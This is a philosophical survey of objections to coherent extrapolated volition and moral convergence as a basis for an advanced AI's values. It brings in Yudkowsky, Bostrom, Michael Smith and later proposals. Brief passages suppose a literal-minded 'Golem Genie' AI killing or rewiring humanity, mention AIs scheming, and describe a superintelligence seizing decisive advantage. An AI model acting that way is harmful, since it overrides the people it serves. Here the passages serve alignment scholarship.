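# Objections to moral convergence as a criterion for choosing the values of advanced AI

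## What the convergence criterion says and what its critics deny

The convergence criterion is the rule that an advanced artificial intelligence should act only on the moral values people would come to agree on if they knew more and had reflected for longer. Its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in *Superintelligence* (2014). A later forum essay, *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, treats CEV as a leading earlier attempt to say what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, should do. Critics of the criterion have objected that moral decisions do not progress, that they should not depend on majority votes, and that demanding convergence among communities ignores individual autonomy.

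The convergence criterion responds to the problem of who chooses an advanced AI's values. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, observed that a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still decide what it wanted at the start. If such a system gained a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead so large that nobody could stop it, those starting values would shape everyone's lives, including the lives of people who reject them. A designer who builds in liberal democracy, a religious law, or the greatest happiness of the greatest number decides for everyone who disagrees. Combining everyone's wishes does not remove this problem, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."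 Somebody must choose the method of combination, and different methods give different results.

His paper deals only with what a powerful AI should do. Building one that reliably does it is a separate problem, which he thinks is harder.

### What a person would want

Yudkowsky began with the example of one person, Fred, choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

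Yudkowsky described Fred's mistake in four ways: Fred is disappointed, he will predictably regret his choice, he wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the plain fact that the diamond was in it. Here all four descriptions imply that he should have chosen B, but in other cases they can conflict. A drug that left Fred content with an empty box would remove both the disappointment and the regret, yet he might well refuse it if he understood what it did. CEV relies mostly on the choice Fred would make with better knowledge, and the difficulty is how far that idea extends beyond plain facts.

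Extrapolation means working out what someone would want under such better conditions. In the diamond case it takes one step, because the Fred who knows about box B differs from the real Fred in a single belief. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asked him the harder question of what code a benevolent AI should run. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet ask, and he would probably write different AIs depending on how his life went. Even so, Fred's present wishes bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them.

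Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky graded them by spread, muddle and distance, terms he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If nobody could say whether you would want a banana tomorrow, because the answer hangs on chance or on facts too complicated to compute, your extrapolated volition about the banana has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and you would complain indignantly if you did not.
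- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance you would find the result incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate one another's wishes only over short distances. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer should stand, because people extrapolate one another badly and strongly tend to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. He held that a machine calls for different precautions, and CEV does use medium distances.

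### The definition, phrase by phrase

CEV extends this treatment from Fred to humankind. Yudkowsky defined it, in what he called poetic terms, as what we would wish for if a series of conditions held, and he explained each condition.

The diamond case illustrates "knew more". The phrase "thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought and prefer it.

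The clause "were more the people we wished we were" adds moral change. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also thinks hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition at medium distance. Fred's disapproval of hatred overrides his hatred because he himself considers it the better attitude, whereas the correction in the earlier example came from a missing fact, the location of the diamond.

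"Had grown up farther together" would require the AI to model how people would argue with and influence one another, since nobody matures in isolation. Yudkowsky wanted this partly for realism and partly because he thought social life helps make people nice. The AI could leave out social influences that people would not think worth including.

The phrase "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" is about predictability. Some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions it has not yet made, and where the course is unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" is about agreement between people. Short definitions tend to merge the two ideas. In the community entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for instance, the AI predicts what idealized people would want and determines "the desires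 which converge". The dispute over the convergence criterion is mainly about agreement between people, which Yudkowsky calls coherence.

The last two clauses of the definition apply to the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI would first work out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count, and then what those desires favour. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" means that the whole procedure could rewrite or replace itself.

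### How much agreement, and for what

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement against it. It rises as more people agree and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. It also rises when people hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. He named no threshold. The closest he came was to suggest, as an illustration, that being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition might be enough for designing whatever comes after CEV.

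The amount of agreement needed also depends on what the AI would do with it. Steering humanity into one narrow range of futures, which closes off nearly everything else, takes far more consensus than ruling one out, which leaves nearly everything else open. Distance and spread weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. The AI should not therefore press people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

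When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the question pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that the inquiry might find that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. He would then permit a small search among reasonable definitions, for example by varying how far to extrapolate. If that also found nothing, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

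Yudkowsky revised these rules a few pages after stating them. He said he had confused two purposes, CEV as a place to live and CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for getting started. An initial dynamic is meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want", and the answer might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. He then made the rules on coherence and influence provisional, allowing them in the starting procedure only if they do not get in the way of improving it. He worried that if every change needed a compromise, people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising, and better rules might have to wait for "unrealistic unanimity". He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure.

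The 2004 text protects dissenters mainly through its rule that a "no" outweighs a "yes". Critics have reason to care about the demotion because it leaves uncertain whether the procedure that makes the first and most consequential decisions would include that rule.

Arbital's later encyclopedia entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restates the proposal with a different emphasis. It has the AI do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. These conditions include no equivalent of growing up together. The LessWrong edition, which names Yudkowsky as its main editor, is listed as last updated in August 2023.

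In the entry's example, nearly everyone might, after extrapolation, want not to be turned into paperclips, but no amount of reflection would make them agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them. If extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the sensible conclusion would be that the definition of extrapolation was flawed. Arbital also warns against trying CEV on a first advanced AI. A project should first build a system for limited tasks, and treat CEV as something people can agree in advance to attempt later.

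### Bostrom's wider category

Bostrom treats CEV as one form of what he calls indirect normativity. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lays out Bostrom's scheme, in which people can try to make a superintelligence safe by limiting what it can do or by selecting what it wants. Designers can select what it wants in four ways. They can write the values down directly. They can domesticate the system by giving it modest aims, such as answering questions. They can start from a creature whose motives are already decent and make it more intelligent, which Bostrom calls augmentation. Or they can use indirect normativity, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 14* glosses as specifying a way to specify what we value, so that the AI does the hard intellectual work.

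Chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* presents indirect normativity as a response to the possibility that we don't know what we truly want or what is in our interest. Bostrom pairs it with a principle of epistemic deference. According to the forum entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, the principle is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to them whenever feasible.

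Bostrom stresses that the definition of CEV leaves much unsettled. He says it has free parameters, which can be set differently to produce different versions of the proposal. One is the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions count, and he asks whether it should include embryos or people with severe dementia. Limiting the base to humans might lead to ungenerous treatment of animals and digital minds. He also describes the alternative of telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and relying on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. A mixed version would have the AI follow CEV except where CEV called for something morally impermissible.

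That alternative is indirect but does not rely on agreement. The same is true of the example in Pablo's forum entry *Indirect normativity*, where the AI takes its values from what a single rational agent would value under idealized conditions. A critic can therefore reject the convergence criterion and still hold that an AI should receive a procedure for finding values instead of a list of them.

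### Kinds of agreement, and what agreement is for

Majority, convergence, consensus and unanimity are easy to confuse. Suppose a hundred people disagree about capital punishment. If sixty of them favour abolition, abolition has a majority. If years of argument then draw most of the others towards abolition, the group's views are converging, even if they never fully agree. If eventually nobody chooses to oppose abolition, the hundred have reached a consensus, though some may privately prefer capital punishment. Unanimity requires that all hundred favour abolition.

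Majority voting is an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many views into one decision, and except in a tie it answers any yes-or-no question, even when people disagree deeply. Convergence is a movement of views toward each other, and it gives an answer only where that movement occurs. It can also be hypothetical. Under CEV, the AI predicts what people would come to want, so nobody has to actually change their mind. How views come together also matters, and no defender of the criterion would count agreement produced by propaganda or fear. Coherence doesn't exactly match any of the four words. It is closest to consensus, but it depends on how strongly people want something as well as how many want it, so Arbital describes CEV as "not necessarily a majority vote".

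Defenders of the convergence criterion can give three different reasons why agreement should count, and an argument that defeats one may not affect the others.

Agreement may be evidence of moral truth. This idea fits moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. When people who started with very different moral views reason carefully and reach the same answer, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct, much as matching results from separate laboratories support a finding. But if realism is true, all of humanity could agree and still be wrong.

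Agreement may instead be what makes a choice right. Someone who holds that no moral facts exist apart from what people would value on reflection may say that an outcome's rightness consists in reflective people agreeing that they want it. On this view, reflective people could not agree on the wrong outcome, because there is no further fact about which outcome is right.

Agreement may instead be a condition of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it even if they think it mistaken. An AI that governs everyone's future would affect billions of people who never chose its designers. On this view, it may govern them only on terms they would endorse, whether or not those terms are morally best.

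Yudkowsky relies mostly on legitimacy, not on agreement as evidence of what is right. In his 2004 paper he writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if its output clashed with his own opinion, though he allows that there might be reasons he had missed. The later theory of rightness, described on Arbital, identifies what is right for any given speaker with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's own mind. Agreement with other people is not part of this definition, though the theory may seem to treat it as evidence. Agreement matters because many people with possibly different volitions must share one AI, and because acting on what they would all want is, in the entry's words, "just about the least jerky thing you can do". Bostrom's alternative of telling the AI to do what is right fits better with treating agreement as evidence,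 since the AI would then look for a moral truth and human agreement could be at most one clue to it.

### What each objection attacks

The first objection is that moral decisions do not progress. Its proponents hold that moral views change with circumstance, upbringing and power, but do not get better as scientific theories do. If so, convergence among extrapolated views would only mean that they had stopped changing, and they would have no better claim to guide an AI than the views people hold today.

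The objection is to treating agreement as evidence, because agreement reached by a process that does not tend towards the truth does not show what is true. Doing without moral realism is not enough to protect Yudkowsky's version from this objection, because preferring extrapolated wishes to present ones requires some sense in which extrapolation improves them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* raises the related doubt that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They are concerned with how natural selection shaped our values, and a person could share that concern while believing that moral progress is possible.

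The objection to majority votes is that majority approval does not make something right. Slavery would be wrong even if most people would still approve of it after any amount of reflection. An AI that acted on what most people would want after reflection would protect the rights of minorities only if the majority wanted it to.

This objection is to the idea that agreement makes a choice right. It also bears on legitimacy, since an outvoted minority may ask why a count of other people's hypothetical wishes should bind it. The objection applies best to plain majority rule. Its force against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on how much coherence differs from a vote in practice, since coherence lets a strongly felt minority wish counter a weak majority one.

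The autonomy objection starts from the fact that a person may reject a value even when her own community and others agree on it. Because she has authority over matters of her own life, no convergence among other people, however wide, entitles an AI to decide those matters for her.

One objection denies that convergence confers legitimacy. Its proponents can accept that convergence is good evidence about ethics and still hold that being right about how someone should live does not give anyone the right to run her life. The objection applies most strongly to proposals that gather the views of cultures or nations. CEV extrapolates individual minds, so it does not exclude dissenters at the outset, but it still combines those minds into a single output that applies to all of them. In questions that Yudkowsky printed with the paper, Christian Rovner said it troubled him that CEV could coerce particular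 people at all. Yudkowsky replied that a procedure built on each individual's separate volition could be a destination but not a starting point.

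## The case for deciding by convergence

### Past moral error

One argument for the convergence criterion starts from moral mistakes that earlier societies made without noticing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and that people living now may still look like barbarians to their descendants. He imagined people discovering that the "common modern practice of X" is a crime against humanity, although X had seemed as normal as slavery once did. His suggestions for X include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools. Nobody today knows which suggestion is right, if any, so a designer cannot correct the mistake directly.

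The argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier societies accepted slavery and other grave wrongs as normal.
2. Nothing suggests that our own society is the exception, so we probably accept some comparable wrong.
3. A very powerful AI that permanently held today's values would make that wrong permanent too.
4. Designers should therefore not fix today's values in such an AI. It should act on the values people would hold once they had seen their mistakes.

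The claim that we probably share the fault is an induction from history. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) supports it by quoting Evan Williams's challenge to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people over race, sex, religion or parentage, start unnecessary wars, or routinely torture prisoners. Williams doubts that there is one, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything important right.

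In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the danger of fixing an AI's values permanently. They imagine Archimedes building a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed inside it. The Greeks thought slavery acceptable, so the machine would have kept treating it as acceptable. Letting its values drift at random would not have helped, because most random changes to an ethical code are foolish or meaningless. Archimedes also should not have written a "super" version of the ethics his civilization admired. They ask instead what strategy we would want him to follow if we could not tell him what he was getting wrong, since we are in the same position relative to the future.

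Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the problem to chess. The builders of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, described what a good move was for and let the machine search, rather than having grandmasters program in good moves. To become more ethical than its makers, an AI would need a comparable description of the ethical question, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that nobody has one. Such an AI would have to recognise some of our departures from ancient Greek ethics as moral progress "as opposed to mere moral instability". Critics who deny that moral views progress think no such difference exists.

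CEV is Yudkowsky's attempt at the description. He complained that everyone else who wrote about the ethics of AI had a short list of great moral principles and no plan for what to do if the list was wrong. An AI given such a list will also ignore whatever the list leaves out. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a designer transfers only ten, the AI may keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Under CEV, the AI predicts which outcomes people would come to regret and avoids them in advance, instead of following a list that could be wrong. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

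This makes it hard for the builders to check the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also pointed out that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of America in 2000, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. A judge's horror is therefore only weak evidence that an extrapolation has failed. It still counts for something, because a broken procedure would also produce horrifying results, but the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

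The argument from past error supports extrapolation much better than it supports agreement. Even universal agreement among free Greeks would not have made slavery right. They lacked the knowledge and reflection that would have changed their minds. An AI that extrapolated the values of one unusually thoughtful person might avoid the Greeks' error as well as one that extrapolated everybody's, so including everybody needs a separate justification.

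### Fairness between people who disagree

Yudkowsky finds that reason in fairness. The programmers of an advanced AI are ordinary people, he writes, and have no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. They will influence the outcome whatever they do, because they choose the starting procedure, but they need not use that influence for their own side. His argument comes to this:

1. People disagree about what a superintelligence should do, and more than one party might build it.
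2. If one builder may install his own morality, his opponents may install theirs when they get the chance.
3. No builder wants his opponents to do that, so each should look for a rule he would be content to see them follow.
4. A rule that extrapolates everyone, and favours no party by name, is one that opposing builders could recommend to each other.
5. Builders who follow it give other people no motive to fight over the starting procedure.

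Yudkowsky tests the argument on Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the world outright and so will object that CEV is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks everyone else whether they want him to give Dennis the world, rather than trying to persuade Dennis. They can't ask for the world themselves, because he will delete their own names from any advice before reading it. Even a completely selfish adviser then does best to recommend ignoring claims like Dennis's. Yudkowsky adds that he has only heard people raise this complaint on Dennis's behalf. If they proposed an alternative of their own, they would have to defend it against objections too.

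Deleting names from advice works against open self-interest, but it doesn't help with a person who sincerely believes that an AI should enforce the true religion, because that advice contains no name to delete. Yudkowsky addresses such people in a longer thought experiment where the programmers belong to al-Qaeda.

He first sets aside the realistic case, in which terrorists who wrote an AI would almost certainly fail at the technical problem and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. Well-funded academics would fail in much the same way, but sooner. He instead supposes that the al-Qaeda programmers are brilliant enough to succeed. They keep all their moral views, including the wish to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they know they are not wise and fear that their own mistakes could spoil the future of Islam.

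One of them asks the others to imagine an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, and to find advice that would keep even him from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. Another replies that the programmer would never take that advice, and asks what would happen if he interpreted the Qur'an wrongly. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from a deep error he does not know he is making. The best way to persuade the programmer to accept it would be to point out that he would want them to follow it too.

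Yudkowsky then puts himself in the American's place and asks what the terrorists would tell him. He thinks they would warn him not to trust his present self, and would tell him to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther with humanity. Because they would still fear that this version would keep his errors, they would also tell him to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would prefer him to include only Muslims, but they would know that he would refuse.

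Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so the terrorists would still be uneasy. They would therefore ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which allows for long education and argument, because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. Neither side knows what to say about volitions so distant that nobody alive could understand them, so both leave that question to the medium-distance volitions. The two sides have chosen the same procedure but expect opposite results.

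A critic can reply that nobody in this story is behind a real veil of ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls used that phrase when he asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The al-Qaeda programmers and Yudkowsky all know who they are. Yudkowsky can prefer that the programmers extrapolate all of humanity rather than a committee of fanatics, and still think that a select group, such as scientific Nobel laureates, would be better than humanity. If he has good grounds for this ranking, he has no reason to give it up just because al-Qaeda would misuse the same freedom. And if the whole future is at stake, a better result may seem to justify excluding most people from the starting procedure.

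The defender's best answer is that the programmers do not know which of their own moral beliefs are mistaken. A programmer who picks the laureates uses a standard of wisdom that may contain the error the procedure was meant to remove. Yudkowsky calls it "taking over the world by proxy" when programmers write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for leaders. And if even the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone.

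That answer is a good argument against confident selection, but it does not make the two positions symmetrical. A person can doubt himself and still be more confident that al-Qaeda is wrong about women than that his own view is wrong. Yudkowsky's argument works only if that person sets the difference aside when he chooses a procedure. The requirement to do so comes from wanting to treat opponents fairly or avoid a fight with them, not from self-doubt alone.

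The motive to fight may not disappear, either. Yudkowsky considers only projects that are cautious and want to avoid conflict, and says he doesn't know whether two such projects would have anything left to fight over. The al-Qaeda programmers accept the procedure partly because they expect it to favour them. If they learned that extrapolation would turn everyone into atheists, they would have a strong reason to interfere. Yudkowsky recognises this, and would advise them to surround any Last Judge with safeguards because he wants them to go on imagining Islam triumphant. The peace therefore depends on neither side learning too much about the result.

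Yudkowsky tries to limit what programmers may do if they dislike the outcome. They may refuse to switch the AI on, and they may try a different starting point, such as an idealized generic human with a push toward altruism, but they should get only about three tries. Choosing among three options conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which he treats as the extent of their influence over the future. A programmer who went through sixteen options would have 4 bits of influence and, in his view, would be well on the way to gerrymandering.

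### Ideal preferences

Philosophers had studied extrapolated wishes for decades before anyone proposed giving them to a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm drew on that work in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them across the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

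Familiar moral theories look dangerous when the genie acts on them. Told that pleasure is the only good, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. A genie told only to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, since that wish is easy to grant and never conflicts with anyone else's. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that thousands of years of moral philosophy have produced no theory that people would be willing to give the genie, and that fifty more years are unlikely to produce one, though they do not claim to have ruled out every theory.

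People cannot just tell an advanced AI what they want, either, because they often do not know. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the face they had actually chosen was solemn.

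Muehlhauser and Helm look for a solution in desires about desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury but wishes he did. Such people distinguish the desires they have from the desires they would choose, and ideal preference theories of value build on that distinction. On these theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed and had reached reflective equilibrium, meaning that she had brought her particular judgements and general principles into agreement.

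The paper lists several advantages of using such preferences in an AI. Extrapolation allows moral progress, which a fixed set of values would stop. It may simplify each person's wants and remove contradictions among them. It may also bring different people's wants closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Yudkowsky also hoped for convergence. He expected some disagreements to disappear when people learned the facts or thought better, and he thought goodwill would add up across people in a way that hatred does not. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, want compatible things.

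The example of Johnny and Abir assumes that a correct extrapolation would make both of them give up their religion. A believer will say that knowing more would bring Abir, or Johnny, closer to God, and the al-Qaeda programmers accepted CEV because they expected this. An ideal preference theory is also about only one person. It explains why Mary's informed wishes should outrank her present ones, but it gives no reason to expect that they will match Ryan's. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how far people's values would converge, and they single out "grown up farther together" as an especially vulnerable part of Yudkowsky's definition.

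### Michael Smith on rational agreement

The philosopher Michael Smith gave a much bolder answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that there are moral facts only if fully rational agents would agree in what they want, and that there is reason to expect they would. The book addressed a puzzle that Hubin describes in *Converging on values*. Moral claims seem objective, and they also seem to motivate people. But if motivation comes from each person's own desires, it is hard to see how a claim could both be objective and motivate people. Smith's solution distinguishes motivating reasons, the desires and beliefs that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify acting. In his account, normative reasons depend on what a person would want if she were fully rational.

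Smith (2024) revisits the argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. On his account, a fully rational person is free of ignorance and error about how to get what she wants. She wants things in proportion to how much she cares about their results, she responds to what she vividly imagines, and her basic desires are general and fit together. Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things. What each had reason to do would then depend on accidents of personality, and morality would not be objective. Smith therefore added that a desire supports a normative reason only if everyone who met the conditions would share it.

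Smith concluded that objectivity requires agreement among all possible rational beings, not just actual people. Suppose all actual people, on reflection, wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. In another possible world everyone might agree on something else, and the agreement in each world would be an accident. By Smith's standard, even if CEV found that all humans agreed, it would have established only a fact about human beings.

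Smith expected agreement partly for historical reasons. He held that moral argument "tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows", a claim that *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes and calls the Historical Thesis. He expected this tendency to continue as religious influence declined and people got better at critical thinking. In Smith's view, when argument changed people's beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would change too, because it is incoherent to judge something desirable without desiring it. How far people actually converge is an empirical question. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not adequately justified either the claim that reasons require convergence or the claim that we can expect it.

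If Smith were right on both counts, the convergence criterion would have very strong support. People would agree once an AI had removed their ignorance and confusion, and any remaining disagreement would show that somebody had not yet reasoned well enough. But *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* calls Smith's condition "deceptively strong" because it demands unanimity, and discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal as a threat to it. One fully rational criminal who still had no wish to stop would defeat Smith's account. Under CEV, others could outweigh his dissent. CEV can therefore accommodate much more disagreement than Smith's theory can, but its defenders cannot rely on Smith's conclusion that whatever reflective people agree on is objectively right.

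Smith now thinks the argument for convergence in his 1994 book fails. He imagines two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who both reason superbly. Each has studied the other's premises and rejected them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, and Shcanlon comes to believe in duties that people could justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises are credible. He cannot pick the premises that lead to the moral truth, because he was relying on agreement among ideal reasoners to show that there is a moral truth. In the book, he had said that groupthink or intellectual arrogance explained failures to converge. He now accepts that he could not define either fault without assuming which moral conclusions were correct.

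He has not given up on objective morality. In his new argument, he starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that acts on its desires and beliefs, and tries to derive moral requirements that bind every agent capable of reflection. If the argument works, moral philosophers will no longer have to wait for people like Singer and Scanlon to persuade each other. Their agreement would also matter less as a guide for an AI, since the AI could in principle follow the derivation itself.

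### Moral reflection without human agreement

A recent proposal also argues from past error but does not require people to agree. In an essay written while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. Under this proposal, the handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, and have already made smaller decisions well. If it happens early, people should be able to reverse it by a legal process.

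If there are moral facts, the AIs should then find them and act on them, whether or not people would agree. If there are none, the AIs should act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up believing that the best world is the one with the most total welfare, 30% would see no reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above some level of welfare. Each view would get seats in proportion to its share, and the AIs would look for a compromise. The parliament doesn't require convergence, whereas CEV would treat this three-way split as a failure to cohere and leave the question open as far as it could.

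The essay argues against waiting for agreement because people may refuse the corrections they most need. Most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, and would probably not care much if a superintelligent AI told them it was a great evil. Because people make the moral changes they resist least, the errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be those they are most reluctant to give up. A defender of CEV can answer that extrapolation is meant to get past this resistance, since it is based on what people would want after they had understood the argument. That answer works only if understanding the argument would change what they want. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it would, because many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

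The essay still gives agreement a role in two places. To stop any one company from using the handover to take power, governments could require AIs from different developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, to converge on a plan before it goes ahead. This safeguard is only as good as the AIs' independence from one another. The essay also approves of language that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which ranks human convergence second. Claude should follow a true universal ethics if there is one. Failing that, it should follow any privileged "basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's different moral traditions grew in ways they endorse. If there is neither, it should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, refined by reflection that people committed to those ideals would accept.

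The proposal gives up most of the argument from fairness. Al-Qaeda's programmers and Yudkowsky could both accept a procedure that extrapolated everyone's values, but neither would willingly hand the world to a machine that had judged the other side's morality to be true. Bentham's Bulldog replies that good decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that human control could exclude vast numbers of digital minds whose interests also count. Humans could keep and govern the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. This would give many people most of what they care about, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a decision about everyone's future needs everyone's endorsement, because the case for handing over most of the universe still rests on how good the results would be.

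## The objection that moral decisions do not progress

Much of the case for the convergence criterion depends on the assumption that reflection improves moral views. Critics dispute this in three ways. Some say there is no moral truth for views to approach. Others accept that there may be one, but say nobody could distinguish progress toward it from aimless drift. Still others think moral decisions are choices, so later ones are not better informed than earlier ones in the way that later science is.

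Moral progress is moral change for the better. The forum post *PhD on moral progress bibliography review* calls such a definition correct but not very informative, and borrows John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. The concept of justice is that people get what they are due, while a conception of justice specifies what they are due. Similarly, two people can share the concept of moral progress but disagree about whether easier divorce counts as progress. A defender of the convergence criterion therefore needs a conception of progress, and has to show that extrapolation would produce progress of that kind.

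### No moral truth to approach

Astronomers' estimates of the distance to the sun have converged over the centuries because the distance is real and bad estimates eventually conflict with observations. Moral anti-realists deny that anything in ethics corrects views in this way. If they are right, moral views that converge are not getting closer to the truth.

The best argument for this position is that we can explain the history of morals without moral truth. The forum essay *Value evolution* compares values to living things, which evolve by becoming better adapted, not by becoming better. It claims that people took up every so-called moral advance when it became economically advantageous to those in power. If the interests of the powerful explain all these changes, moral truth plays no part in explaining them, and we have no reason to believe in it.

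That historical claim is so broad that a single reform that succeeded against the interests of the powerful would refute it. Even if it were true, people's reasons for adopting a view don't settle whether the view is an improvement. Shipowners may have bought better charts only to save money, but the charts were still better. The anti-realist will answer that we can check a chart against a coastline but have nothing comparable for checking a moral view.

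But moral decisions can improve even if there is no independent moral truth for them to approach. Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he misjudged where the diamond was, does better by his own standard when he learns the truth, and we can say so without believing that diamonds are good in themselves. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of improvement when he says that all he can do is take the reply his extrapolated self would give "and call it the right answer." Anti-realism therefore defeats the claim that agreement is evidence of moral truth, but it does not rule out that extrapolated wishes are better than present ones, because a person can have good reasons of her own to prefer them.

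### Telling improvement from drift

Suppose there is a moral truth. The forum post *Two questions about CEV that worry me* asks what evidence we have that past changes in values brought people closer to it, other than that modern values are good by their own standards. *Value evolution* claims that there could be no such evidence even in principle. If a society agreed that other values were superior to its own, it would already hold them, so no society could ever observe itself improving. This claim is too strong, because people often hold values they think inferior. A man may admit, for example, that he cares too little about strangers and wish he cared more.

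The challenge about evidence is harder to answer, as a simple model shows. In the model, a society's position on a moral question is a number that rises or falls by one each decade according to a coin toss. After *n* decades, it is typically about √*n* steps from where it started. A historian who measures the past against her own values will find that people ten decades ago were typically about 3.2 steps away from her, and people thirty decades ago about 5.5. To her, history will look like gradual movement toward her own views, even though every change was random.

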